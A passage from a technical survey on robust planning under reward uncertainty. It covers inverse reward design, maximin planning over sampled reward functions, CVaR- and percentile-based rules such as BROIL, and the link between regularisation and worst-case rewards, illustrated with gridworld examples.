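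The inference therefore replaces the accidental value with the prior, without showing that lava is dangerous. A prior that allowed no negative weights for lava would produce no caution about it.

Weights can also stay uncertain because features always occur together. If two sensors both recognise the target correctly in training, only the sum of their weights affects the robot's behaviour there, so proxies with weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, −1) are equivalent. If the sensors later disagree about a cell, these proxies give it very different rewards.

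Inverse reward design can fail to infer how much a feature matters, even if the feature varies in training, when the best choice never depended on it. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Alice, who tunes a flight-shopping program until it buys the nonstop flight she wants. She forgets to penalise overnight flights, and the program never wrongly picks one. Her reward function shows that the nonstop flight was best, but not whether she would pay more to avoid an overnight flight.

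This approach depends on a model of how the designer chose the proxy reward. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) uses a simpler model in which the proxy is independent of the environment given the true reward, so it cannot account for penalties that are missing because the designer never encountered the thing that needed penalising.

### Planning for the worst sampled function

Planning with the mean weights would maximise the expected reward but waste the information about uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead sample weights $w_1,\dots,w_K$ from the posterior and plan for the worst of them, in one of two ways. The trajectory-wide version holds each sampled function fixed for the whole run:

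$$\max_{\xi}\ \min_i\ w_i \cdot \phi(\xi).$$

This is maximin over a finite list, restricted to single trajectories. The per-step version takes the minimum separately in every state:

$$\max_{\xi}\ \sum_{s_t \in \xi}\ \min_i\ w_i \cdot \phi(s_t).$$

Giving each state the lowest reward that any sampled function assigns it produces an ordinary MDP, which any standard solver can handle. Like the step-by-step calculation for maximin, this is more cautious than planning against a single worst function throughout, because the worst function can change from one state to the next.

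That extra caution helps when the sample is small. In the following example, a robot can reach the target in three steps, one of them across lava, or in seven steps around the lava. Each step subtracts 1 from the total reward.

| Function | Lava cell | Target | Total through lava | Total going round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −20 | 30 | 7 | 23 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 3 | −3 |
| C | −20 | 4 | −19 | −3 |

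If the sample contains only A and B, the trajectory-wide planner crosses the lava, because its worst total there is 3, compared with −3 for going round. Function A assigns lava a large penalty, but it also assigns the target a high enough value to keep the total acceptable. The per-step planner combines the lava value from A with the target value from B, scores the lava route at −19 and goes round. The trajectory-wide planner also goes round once C is in the sample, because C assigns low values to both lava and the target.

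Functions like C can be rare. If the lava weight and the target weight each have a one-in-five chance of being low, independently, only one function in 25 has both low. Ten samples have about a 34% chance of including such a function, but about an 80% chance of including a low lava weight and a low target weight, possibly in different functions. The gap widens with each additional terrain type. The per-step planner is therefore less sensitive to a poor sample, although the reward it guards against may not match any function in the posterior.

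Planning for the worst sampled reward becomes more cautious as the number of samples grows. If the prior for the lava weight is a normal distribution, the lowest of 10 samples is on average about 1.5 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of 100 is about 2.5 below. *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) compared the per-step minimum over 10 and 100 samples with a planner that subtracts the variance of the reward from its mean. In its small gridworlds, subtracting the variance once gave the best combination of low regret and low variance. The cautious planners also tended to pass up routes that were safe enough and well rewarded.

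Caution can also come from the prior alone. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) studies a Bayesian agent whose true rewards lie between 0 and 1 but whose beliefs allow a reward of $-L$, a large negative number. After a long run of high rewards, the agent expects little gain from a novel scheme and a possible large loss, so it avoids the scheme without any worst-case minimisation. A mentor takes control whenever the predicted value drops below a threshold. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's total regret against its best mentor grows more slowly than time. Unlike the robot in inverse reward design, this agent observes its rewards.

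### Three choices of reference point

Both versions of the planner depend on where each sampled function has its zero, as the example with two actions showed. The appendix to the 2017 paper considers three ways of fixing the zero:

- The initial state. Its features become the zero vector, so that staying put is worth 0 under every function. When the sampled functions disagree strongly about everything else, the robot stays where it is, or tries to.
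- The training feature counts. The average features that the robot would meet while optimising the proxy in training become the zero vector. The robot then falls back on looking for a trajectory whose features match those.
- The log normaliser. Each function's total for a trajectory is reduced by a constant of its own, $c_i = \log \int \exp(w_i \cdot \phi(\xi))\, d\xi$, which reflects how much reward is available under that function.

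With the log normaliser, planning for the worst case comes close to minimax regret. Suppose that there are $N$ possible trajectories, and let $V^*(w)$ be the reward of the best one. The sum of the exponentials is at least its largest term and at most $N$ times that term, so

$$V^*(w) \;\le\; \log \sum_{\xi} \exp(w \cdot \phi(\xi)) \;\le\; V^*(w) + \log N.$$

The log normaliser is thus a smoothed version of the best achievable value, and subtracting it leaves minus the regret, with an error of at most $\log N$. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) uses the same smoothing in its planner, but multiplies the values by a factor $k$ before the exponential and divides the logarithm by $k$ afterwards. As $k$ grows, the error shrinks to zero, so the trajectory-wide worst case becomes minimax regret over single trajectories.

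This choice matters a lot in the route example. The Road is the familiar terrain, so a reference taken from training gives the Road a value of about 0 on either ground.

| Case | Reference | Worst score, Road | Worst score, Field | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava | training (the Road) | 0 | −106 | Road |
| Lava | log normaliser | −4.02 | −106 | Road |
| Gold | training (the Road) | 0 | −11 | Road |
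| Gold | log normaliser | −44 | −11 | Field |

The approximation is good here because the totals are far apart. It is poor when rewards are small and there are many trajectories. With four possible moves and 20 steps, there are $N = 4^{20}$ trajectories, and $\log N$ is about 28. If their totals differ by much less than 1, the log normaliser is close to $\log N$ plus the average total. Since $\log N$ is the same for every reward function, it doesn't affect the choice, so the reference becomes the average total instead of the best one. The link to regret also weakens in the per-step version, where the minimum can come from a different reward function at each step.

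### The Lavaland experiments

Lavaland is a gridworld, a map of square cells on which the robot moves in four directions. Each cell is target, dirt, grass or lava. The true reward favours reaching the target quickly, staying off the grass and avoiding lava. The training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test map is 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues generated the maps at random, making neighbouring cells more likely to share a terrain type, and measured the share of runs in which the robot touched lava.

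In two versions, the robot has features that indicate the terrain directly. The side-effect version has one indicator for each terrain type, including lava, but the training map does not test the weight on lava. The reward-hacking version has two sensors with three indicators each. The sensors' readings match in training, but in the test one sensor registers a lava cell as grass and the other registers it as the target. A robot that takes the proxy literally may head for such cells if they are closer than the real target. The cautious planner prefers a cell that both sensors register as the target, because that cell's value does not depend on how the weight is divided between the sensors.

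The two harder versions have no terrain indicators. Each cell produces 50 numbers, drawn from a normal distribution whose mean and variance depend on the hidden terrain type. The designer wants a reward of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and has forgotten that lava might exist. In the raw-observation version, the proxy is a linear function of the 50 numbers, fitted to 1,000 examples of the three familiar terrains. In the classifier version, a program first labels each cell as target, dirt or grass, and the proxy assigns rewards to the labels.

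Before the main experiment, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared planners on the side-effect and reward-hacking versions. Minimising per step made the biggest difference and was substantially more robust, which they attribute to the small-sample problem. Among the reference points, the training feature counts did best. They suggest this is because the test maps resemble the training map, so the robot can usually find a trajectory with similar features, and they expect the best choice to vary with the situation. The outcome measure may also have contributed. It counts only contact with lava, so it favours a reference point that keeps the robot on familiar terrain and does not penalise missed gains.

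The main experiment compared a robot that optimises the proxy literally with robots that use either approximation of the posterior and plan for the worst case. Inverse reward design led to fewer runs that entered lava in both versions with terrain indicators, and results with raw observations were similar. The classifier version was much harder for every method. With many lava cells on the map, the classifier is likely to label at least one as a target, which misleads the literal robot. Inverse reward design also suffers because the classifier's output has already lost information about the terrain. If a lava cell and a target cell receive identical features, every possible set of weights gives them the same reward, so worst-case planning cannot distinguish them.

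These results show that, in a small, controlled setting, the posterior remains uncertain about the weights it should be uncertain about. They show less about how good the resulting behaviour is, because a robot that never moved would score perfectly on contact with lava, and the measure does not show how often the cautious robots reached the target. The researchers also chose the planner using two of the four versions in the main experiment, which somewhat favours the method in those two. The experiments did not include a designer trying to write a good proxy. The proxy was drawn at random in the versions with indicators, and the researchers fixed its values in the others.

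Hadfield-Menell and colleagues name several limits of their method. It assumes that the true reward is close to some linear function of the features, an assumption that fails if, for example, the features are the red, green and blue values of each cell. Its simple model of designer error does not account for systematic mistakes. The inference requires solving planning problems, which is a bottleneck in anything larger than a gridworld. The robot also avoids good surprises along with bad ones.

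### Evidence from several rewards

Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, tested the inference on reward functions that people wrote. Participants, 30 for a gridworld and 60 for a simulated robot arm, moved sliders until the robot followed a path shown on the screen. They tuned either a single function for all the training environments or a separate function for each. The inference combines the separate functions by multiplying their likelihoods, each computed in the environment its function was written for. Tuning separate functions took 51% less time on average than tuning a single one and led to about 70% less regret in new environments.

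The study also isolates the value of treating a proxy as evidence. In the gridworld, planning with the posterior from the single function gave lower regret than optimising that function literally. All planning used the posterior mean, so the study supports the inference method but does not test worst-case planning. The participants also copied a path they could see, which is easier than deciding what the robot should do.

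Ratner and colleagues found that regret was lower after training on environments where few reward functions produce the desired path. These environments are harder to design rewards for, but they leave fewer reward weights untested. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) gives a general reason for using several environments. Within one fixed environment, most kinds of data leave similar ambiguity about the reward, while data from different environments can rule out different reward functions.

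Designers also revise their rewards, and He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, treat each revision as further evidence about the true reward. They keep a collection of candidate weight vectors, reweight each by how well it explains the latest revision, and resample. The calculation assumes that successive drafts are independent given the true reward. This assumption is doubtful because one person is likely to overlook the same thing in each draft, and it can make the posterior too confident. He and Dragan, Mindermann and colleagues, Liampas and *CRED* (2026) also choose what to ask or show the designer next.

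Multiplying likelihoods fails when the sources conflict. In an example from Krasheninnikov and colleagues, Alice says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. A model that trusts her words and one that trusts her behaviour confidently infer different rewards. Every candidate reward is then very unlikely under at least one model, and the product of the likelihoods can favour almost any of them. At least one model is wrong, so Krasheninnikov and colleagues want a broader distribution that covers both possibilities.

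Multitask Inverse Reward Design builds its distribution over reward functions from simulated behaviour. To produce one sample, it picks a random fraction $b$, simulates a set of trajectories in which a share $b$ comes from optimising the first reward and the rest from optimising the second, and infers the single reward function that best explains the whole set. Optimising any function in the distribution gives feature counts that are a weighted average of those from optimising the two original rewards. The resulting behaviour therefore has a true value at least as high as the worse of the two original behaviours, whatever the true reward is. This bound applies to the training environment, where the method simulates the trajectories.

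The bound can make a planner give up an option that might be valuable, as a small cooking gridworld illustrates. One reward gives 3 for cake, the other gives 3 for toast, and both give 1 for pasta. Pasta needs flour, while cake and toast both need dough, and turning flour into dough is irreversible. Both rewards lead to cake or toast, so every sampled function does too. A planner that tries to keep its options open therefore makes the dough and gives up the pasta. A variant of the method also considers rewards that take each weight from either source, such as one that values only pasta, and with it the planner keeps the flour. Which result is better depends on whether the two sources are reliable about pasta. This matters just as much for a worst-case planner, which guards only against functions that the distribution contains.

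### Reducing the cost of the inference

Each sample in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' method requires a full run of inverse reinforcement learning, which they expect to take too much computation in realistic environments. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) addresses the same problem for learning from demonstrations. The usual methods propose a reward function, solve the planning problem to find its Q-values (the value of each action in each state, assuming good behaviour afterwards), and check how well these explain the demonstrations, often thousands of times. Bajgar and colleagues' method instead proposes the Q-values and computes the reward from them, which takes little computation because the reward of an action is its Q-value minus the discounted value of the states that follow. Since the second approximation in inverse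 reward design turns the proxy into pretended demonstrations, the same method could in principle be used there too.

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the idea to Atari games by fitting an approximate posterior over Q-values instead of sampling from the exact one. Training took about 90 minutes on one GPU for Pong and about seven hours for Space Invaders. In a gridworld with one cell of unknown reward, accounting for the posterior's uncertainty changes the agent's route. When the agent plans with the mean reward, cutting through the unknown cell has a Q-value of 8.0, compared with 5.2 for going round, so the agent cuts through. When the planner subtracts two standard deviations from the mean, the value of cutting through drops to 2.7 and the agent goes round.

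## Percentile and tail-risk rules between the worst case and the average

A planner that guards against the worst sampled reward function becomes more cautious as extra computing power lets it draw more samples, whereas a planner that subtracts two standard deviations from the mean reward stays equally cautious. For a normally distributed value, the lowest of 100 samples is on average about 2.5 standard deviations below the mean, the lowest of 1,000 is about 3.2 below, and this distance grows without limit with the number of samples.

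The number of samples can change which action the planner chooses. Suppose a safe action is worth 0 and a risky one has a normally distributed value with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. A planner that compares the lowest sampled values takes the risky action 79% of the time with 10 samples, 10% of the time with 100, and practically never with 1,000. With few samples, the choice also depends heavily on which reward functions happen to be drawn. In the gold case of the route example, suppose the posterior probability of bad ground is 0.1. A planner with 10 samples has a 35% chance of drawing no bad-ground function, in which case it crosses the Field. Otherwise it takes the Road.

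### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

One remedy is to fix the share of the posterior that counts as bad luck, so that more samples only improve the estimate. The value of a policy under a randomly drawn reward function, $X = r \cdot f$, is a random number. Its value at risk (VaR) at level $\alpha$ is the highest value that the policy reaches with probability at least $\alpha$:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha[X] = \sup\{x : P(X \ge x) \ge \alpha\}.$$

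With $\alpha = 0.9$, the value at risk (VaR) is the 10th percentile. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average over the worst $1-\alpha$ of outcomes, here the worst 10%. For a normal distribution, the VaR is 1.28 standard deviations below the mean and the CVaR is 1.75 below.

The risk here comes from uncertainty about which reward function is true, not from chance in a single run. *Decision Making and Reinforcement Learning under Parameter Uncertainty* (Mannor, 2007) illustrates the difference with a mail-order catalogue. Whether one customer buys is partly chance, which no amount of data removes. A firm with two million customers cares about the average over all of them, which is uncertain because the firm can only estimate how customers behave.

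VaR does not depend on how bad the outcomes beyond its cut-off are. In the lava case with a 0.1 probability of bad ground, the Field is worth 10 with probability 0.9, so its VaR at level 0.9 is 10, higher than the Road's 6. A VaR planner therefore chooses the Field, although it is worth −100 one time in ten and its average value is −1. If the probability of bad ground rises to 0.11, the Field's VaR drops to −100 and the planner switches to the Road. The Field's CVaR over the worst 10% is −100 at both probabilities.

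VaR can also penalise hedging. Suppose two Fields like the one in the lava case each have an 8% chance of bad ground and are never both bad. Each has a VaR of 10 at level 0.9. An agent that picks either with equal probability improves its worst expected return from −100 to −45, but it gets −45 under 16% of the reward functions, so its VaR falls to −45. Its CVaR rises from −78 for a single Field to −45 for the mix. Such dips between two good policies make VaR hard to optimise, whereas the CVaR of a mix is never below the average of the CVaRs of its parts.

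A list of samples needs some care, because averaging all the values at or below the VaR can give the wrong answer. In the lava case, every value of the Field is at or below its VaR of 10, so that average would be −1. A formula that Rockafellar and Uryasev published in 2000 works for any distribution:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[X] = \max_{\sigma}\left(\sigma - \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\ \sigma - X)\big]\right).$$

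At $\sigma = 10$, the Field falls short of $\sigma$ by 110 with probability 0.1, so its average shortfall is 11. Dividing by 0.1 gives 110, and $10 - 110 = -100$, as expected.

### Percentile optimisation

Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, maximise the value that a policy reaches with a chosen probability:

$$\max_{f \in F,\; y}\ y \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(r \cdot f \ge y) \ge 1 - \varepsilon.$$

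This is the policy with the highest VaR at level $1-\varepsilon$. Mannor's slides state that the problem is NP-hard in general, even if the transitions are known. But it becomes tractable when the rewards have a joint normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The value $r \cdot f$ is a weighted sum of the rewards, so it is normal too, and its percentile is its mean minus a fixed number of standard deviations:

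$$\max_{f \in F}\ \ \mu \cdot f - z_\varepsilon \,\big\|\Sigma^{1/2} f\big\|_2.$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the multiplier $z_\varepsilon$ is 1.28, and the norm is the standard deviation of the policy's value. For $\varepsilon$ below one half, this is a second-order cone program, a convex problem that commercial software solves efficiently. The covariance matrix lets the planner distinguish shared from separate uncertainty. If all gravel has the same unknown reward, crossing ten patches instead of one multiplies the standard deviation by ten, but if the patches vary independently, it multiplies it by only about three.

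In Mannor's machine-replacement example, one cost has a mean of 100 and a variance of 800, and another has a mean of 130 and a variance of 20. The first is lower on average, but it has a 1% chance of exceeding 166, while the second has a 1% chance of exceeding about 140. A planner that compares costs at the 99th percentile therefore prefers the second.

With normal rewards, VaR and CVaR differ only in the multiplier on the standard deviation. At the 10% level, the multiplier is 1.28 for VaR and 1.75 for CVaR, so CVaR at 10% is the same rule as VaR at about 4%. The two measures can recommend very different policies only when the rewards are not normally distributed, as in the lava case.

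When the transitions are also uncertain, Delage and Mannor maximise a second-order approximation of the expected value. The result approaches the percentile solution as more data are collected. Mannor puts the practical limit at about 1,000 states.

### Blending the mean with the tail

Posteriors from demonstrations are rarely normal and usually come as a list of samples. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, therefore replace VaR with CVaR, which they can optimise exactly for any such list. They also add the mean, because a planner that looks only at the tail may never merge onto a busy motorway. Their method, BROIL, maximises

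$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}[\psi(f, r)] + (1-\lambda)\, \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[\psi(f, r)],$$

where $\psi$ measures how well the policy does under $r$. With $\lambda = 1$ this is expected-value planning, and with $\lambda = 0$ only the tail counts.

If $\psi$ is the policy's value and the samples $r_1,\dots,r_N$ are equally likely, the problem is a linear program over occupancy measures:

$$\max_{f \in F,\; \sigma,\; z \ge 0}\ \lambda\, \bar r \cdot f + (1-\lambda)\left(\sigma - \frac{1}{(1-\alpha)N}\sum_i z_i\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad z_i \ge \sigma - r_i \cdot f.$$

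The variable $z_i$ is how far the policy falls short of $\sigma$ under the reward function $r_i$. The program adds one variable and one constraint per sample, plus the variable $\sigma$. With 200 samples, $\alpha = 0.995$ and $\lambda = 0$, the tail is a single sample and the program returns the maximin policy. With $\alpha = 0.95$, it averages the worst ten of 200 samples, or the worst 100 of 2,000, so the degree of caution no longer depends on the sample count. Solving a gridworld with 3,600 states took about two minutes on a laptop, not counting the time to infer the posterior.

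Brown and colleagues also offer a version that measures performance against the demonstrator:

$$\psi(f, r) = r \cdot f - r \cdot f_E,$$

where $f_E$ is the demonstrator's occupancy measure. Ordinary regret compares a policy with the best one for each reward function, but here the comparison is always with the same policy, which the agent may outperform. In practice, the planner estimates the demonstrator's feature counts from a few trajectories. If the agent meets some feature exactly as often as the demonstrator did, the uncertain weight of that feature cancels out and adds no risk. Visiting something the demonstrator never visited adds risk. The demonstrator thus serves as a reference point, with value zero under every reward function. This changes only the tail term, since subtracting $r \cdot f_E$ lowers every policy's mean by the same amount.

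### What the two case studies found

Brown and colleagues tested the value version on a machine with four stages of wear, where the agent can replace parts or do nothing at each stage. The cost of doing nothing is low on average but has a long tail, which grows as the machine ages. They drew 2,000 cost functions from the prior and set $\alpha = 0.99$, so the tail was the worst 20. The expected-value policy never repairs the machine. With $\lambda = 0$, the agent sometimes repairs it in stages 2 and 3 and always in stage 4. Policies between these two gave up a little average value for a large improvement in CVaR.

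The other study gives the agent one demonstration in a small grid with white and red cells and an exit. The demonstrator avoids red cells and heads for the exit, but never visits the top right corner, where the shortest way out crosses red. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 reward functions from the posterior and set $\alpha = 0.95$. With $\lambda = 0$, the most cautious setting, the version that measures regret against the demonstrator avoids red completely. The version that uses plain value takes a shortcut through a red cell, because some sampled functions penalize white cells nearly as much as red ones and a longer route crosses more white cells. The two versions use the same posterior and differ only in their reference point.

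In the grid study, both versions of BROIL outperformed LPAL, which is a maximin method, and maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which ignores risk. But the comparison used the same posterior that BROIL had optimised against. The linear program finds the best possible blend of mean and CVaR for those samples, so no other policy could have beaten it on both. The experiment shows how large the gap is, but not how any of the policies would perform under a true reward function.

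### Training without known transitions

The linear program needs a finite set of states and known transitions. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* removes both requirements. The method, PG-BROIL, trains a neural network policy by repeating four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its trajectories.
2. Score the same trajectories under each of the $N$ sampled reward functions, which gives $N$ estimated values.
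3. Find the best $\sigma$ in the CVaR formula. It is always one of the $N$ values, so the method can try them all.
4. Change the policy to make actions that score well more likely, with extra weight on the reward functions whose value is at or below $\sigma$.

Each reward function outside the tail has weight $\lambda$ times its probability, and each one in the tail has weight $(\lambda + (1-\lambda)/(1-\alpha))$ times its probability. With $\alpha = 0.95$ and $\lambda = 0.8$, a function in the tail counts six times as much as an equally probable one outside it. Scoring the trajectories $N$ times takes more computation but no extra interaction with the environment.

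In one of the tests that gave the agent a known distribution over rewards, a robot heads for a goal and can cut through grey regions, which give a bonus of 5 on average but carry a 5% chance of a penalty of 500. With high $\lambda$ the robot drove straight through them, and with low $\lambda$ it avoided them almost entirely. Training became unstable when $\lambda$ was close to 0. The policy for $\lambda = 0$ had a worse mean and a worse CVaR than the one for $\lambda = 0.2$. With exact optimisation its CVaR could not be worse, since $\lambda = 0$ maximises CVaR alone.

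In other tests, the agent inferred a posterior from three to five comparisons between demonstrations. The table compares PG-BROIL with Bayesian REX, which trains on the mean reward of a posterior inferred in the same way.

| Task | Measure | PG-BROIL | Bayesian REX | $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trash collection | pieces collected | 8.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| | steps in the forbidden region | 0.1 | 1.2 | |
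| Robot arm | steps at the target | 102.0 | 94.5 | 0.15 |
| | steps in the uncertain region | 1.7 | 13.5 | |
| Atari Boxing | game score | 23.9 | 1.6 | 0.3 |

The robot-arm task is the clearest test of caution. No demonstration entered the uncertain region, and the region's inferred weight ranged from −1 to +1. The mean happened to be positive, so the agent trained on the mean reward often entered the region, while PG-BROIL mostly stayed out. There were only three training runs and episodes varied widely, so the difference in steps at the target means little.

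The gain in trash collection probably has another cause. The mean reward gave about equal weight to collecting trash and to staying in the white region where the trash lies. An agent can do both, so collecting trash is close to optimal under the mean reward too, but the Bayesian REX policy seems to have learned mainly to stay in the region, which is easier. Some of the sampled functions gave the white region a negative weight. Emphasising these functions removed the reward for idling and may have made a good policy easier to find. The figure for the forbidden region is also uncertain, because another table in the appendix reports 2.0 steps there for PG-BROIL after the same amount of training, instead of 0.1.

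### The route example and the choice of λ

Suppose bad ground has probability 0.1 and the tail is the worst 10%. The CVaR of each route is then its value on bad ground.

| Case | Route | Mean | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | Road | 6 | 6 |
| Gold | Field | 44.5 | −5 |
| Lava | Road | 6 | 6 |
| Lava | Field | −1 | −100 |

In the gold case, the Field's blended score is $-5 + 49.5\lambda$, which exceeds 6 once $\lambda$ is above about 0.22. In the lava case, the Road scores higher at every $\lambda$. Randomising between the routes does not help, because the blended score changes linearly with the probability of taking each one.

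Any $\lambda$ above 0.22 thus takes the valuable gamble and refuses the ruinous one. This includes $\lambda = 1$, which is plain expected-value planning, so the blend has no advantage over the mean in these two cases. It makes a difference in the lava case only if bad ground is less likely. At a probability of 0.03, the Field's mean is 6.7 and an expected-value planner crosses it. The Field's CVaR is −23, so a blended planner takes the Road unless $\lambda$ is above 0.98.

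Brown and colleagues leave the user to choose a $\lambda$ that suits the application. They contrast a car that meets an unknown object on the road with a vacuuming robot that meets an unknown pattern on the floor, and argue that the car should be much more cautious. If the sampled reward functions had the right scale, an expected-value planner would already account for this difference, since a crash is far worse than a dirty carpet. Often they don't. In the grid study, Brown and colleagues rescaled every sampled weight vector to length 1 because scaling a reward function does not change its optimal policy. Scaling does change how much the function counts in an average. Rescaling each function in the lava case the same way, with the values of the two routes as its weights, raises the Field's mean above the Road's, and the blended planner then crosses the Field whenever $\lambda$ exceeds 0.84.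 Here $\lambda$ partly makes up for the differences in stakes that the rescaling removed.

The experiments offer little guidance on how to choose $\lambda$. The best values for PG-BROIL were 0.8 for trash collection and 0.3 for Boxing, but finding them required measuring performance on the real task, which a designer can't do without knowing the true reward. Changing the level $\alpha$ has a similar effect to changing $\lambda$. For normally distributed rewards, the blend with $\lambda = 0.27$ and the worst 10% is equivalent to the 10th-percentile rule. In the PG-BROIL experiments, $\lambda$ hardly mattered when $\alpha$ was 0.8 or less.

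Like maximin, the blend depends on the choice of zero points. Subtracting 60 from both good-ground totals in the gold case made maximin switch to the Field, and it also makes the Field win here at every $\lambda$.

### When the posterior is wrong

Unlike maximin, which protects against every function in the reward set, however improbable, CVaR protects against a function only in proportion to the probability the posterior gives it. If the posterior in the lava case puts the probability of bad ground at 0.003, the Field's CVaR over the worst 10% is 6.7, and even a planner with $\lambda = 0$ crosses it. If the true probability is 0.1, crossing gives the agent 7 less on average than taking the Road. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their method "does not guarantee safety", because it is robust only to the uncertainty in the agent's learned reward model.

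Ruan, Chen and Ho (2023), in *Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity*, guard against a wrong distribution by planning for the worst one within a given distance of an estimate. They too blend the mean with a tail measure, but they use VaR rather than CVaR because CVaR depends on rare extreme samples and is harder to estimate when these are few. They tested this by using each measure to pick the better of two actions from 1,000 samples of fat-tailed distributions. Using VaR led to the correct choice more often, and its advantage grew as the tails became fatter. Their model also beat BROIL on the mean and VaR in their experiments, although BROIL does not try to maximise VaR.

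For normal distributions and a suitable distance measure, they prove that planning for the worst nearby distribution is the same as using a stricter percentile on the original estimate. The extra caution is therefore proportional to the estimate's existing spread. If the estimate wrongly treats the Field's reward as certain, a stricter percentile changes nothing.

With ordinary Euclidean distance, the protection for the mean term instead subtracts $\theta \|f\|_2$ from the score, where $\theta$ is the allowed distance. This penalty is smallest when the agent spreads its visits evenly, and it treats familiar and unfamiliar states alike. In the lava case with a 0.1 probability of bad ground, it makes an expected-value planner cross the Field some of the time once $\theta$ exceeds 7, because it allows for errors in the Road's reward as large as those in the Field's.

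How hard the percentile problem is to solve also depends on how the planner describes the possible distributions. *Distributionally robust chance-constrained Markov decision processes* (2022) shows that the problem is still a second-order cone program if rewards can take any value and the planner knows only the distribution's moments or its phi-divergence from an estimate. The problem becomes a mixed-integer program, which can take exponentially long to solve, if the planner instead knows only the distribution's Wasserstein distance from an estimate, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

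## Maximin training with rewards close to a proxy

A planner can weight errors in the reward by how often a trusted policy visits each state, instead of using Euclidean distance. It then needs only a proxy reward and a reference policy whose behaviour people already accept, with no posterior or list of candidate functions. The reference can be typical human driving for an automated car, or the model before reinforcement learning for a language model. This form of maximin suits neural network agents, whose state spaces are usually too large for the maximin linear program.

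### The worst case as a penalty

Let $\tilde r$ be the proxy and $d$ the occupancy measure of the reference policy. In this section, occupancy measures include a factor of $1-\gamma$, so that their entries add up to 1 and $r \cdot f$ is an average reward per step. The reward set contains every function whose average squared difference from the proxy, over the state-action pairs that the reference policy visits, is at most $\varepsilon^2$:

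$$R_\varepsilon = \Big\{\, r : \sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\,\big(r(s,a) - \tilde r(s,a)\big)^2 \le \varepsilon^2 \Big\}.$$

An opponent who wants to hurt a policy $f$ chooses a deviation $\delta = r - \tilde r$. This changes the policy's value by

$$\delta \cdot f = \sum_{s,a} \big(\sqrt{d}\,\delta\big)\left(\frac{f}{\sqrt{d}}\right).$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, such a sum of products is never lower than minus the product of the lengths of the two vectors. The length of the vector $\sqrt{d}\,\delta$ is at most $\varepsilon$, so

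$$\min_{r \in R_\varepsilon} r \cdot f \;=\; \tilde r \cdot f \;-\; \varepsilon \sqrt{\sum_{s,a} \frac{f(s,a)^2}{d(s,a)}}.$$

The opponent reaches this bound by lowering each reward in proportion to $f/d$, the ratio of the policy's visits to the reference policy's.

Suppose there are two state-action pairs and $d = (0.99, 0.01)$. A policy that stays at $d$ has a sum of 1 under the root, so its penalty is $\varepsilon$. A policy with $f = (0.5, 0.5)$ has a sum of $0.25/0.99 + 0.25/0.01 \approx 25.25$, so its penalty is about $5.0\varepsilon$. Against this policy, the opponent lowers the reward of the common pair by only $0.1\varepsilon$ and that of the rare pair by almost $10\varepsilon$. The distance gives errors on the rare pair a weight of only 0.01, so the set contains reward functions with large errors there. If the reference policy never visits a pair, the set places no limit on its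 reward, and any policy that visits it has an infinite penalty.

The sum under the root equals $1 + \chi^2(f \,\|\, d)$, where the chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ measures how far $f$ is from $d$ and is 0 when they are equal. The root is a convex function of $f$, so in a small MDP with known transitions the whole problem is a second-order cone program. The penalty depends on how rarely the reference policy visits a state, not on how bad that state could be.

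### Regularisation as reward uncertainty

Adding a penalty to a training objective is called regularisation. Reinforcement learning researchers often penalise a policy for being too predictable or for straying from a default, mainly to encourage exploration and stabilise training. According to a theorem in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (2021), a policy trained with such a penalty is exactly one that maximises its value against a worst-case reward.

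*Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (2021) and its later version, *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023), make the link explicit for known transitions. The penalty is the support function of the reward set, which is the largest value a linear function takes on the set. For example, if the opponent can change the rewards of the actions in each state by a vector of length at most $\alpha$, the penalty in that state is $\alpha$ times the length of the vector of action probabilities. With four actions, the penalty is $\alpha$ for a policy that always takes the same action and $\alpha/2$ for one that chooses evenly. Training against this set therefore encourages the agent to randomise in every state, but does not keep it out of unfamiliar states.

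These theorems assume that the opponent chooses the rewards separately in each state. The derivation of the $\chi^2$ penalty does not need this assumption, because it works with the occupancy measure as a whole.

The most common penalty for language models is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(f \,\|\, d) = \sum f \log (f/d)$, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$. It also has a reward set, which follows from a standard formula for the KL divergence:

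$$\tilde r \cdot f - \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(f \,\|\, d) \;=\; \min_r \Big\{\, r \cdot f \;:\; \sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\, e^{(\tilde r(s,a) - r(s,a))/\alpha} \le 1 \Big\}.$$

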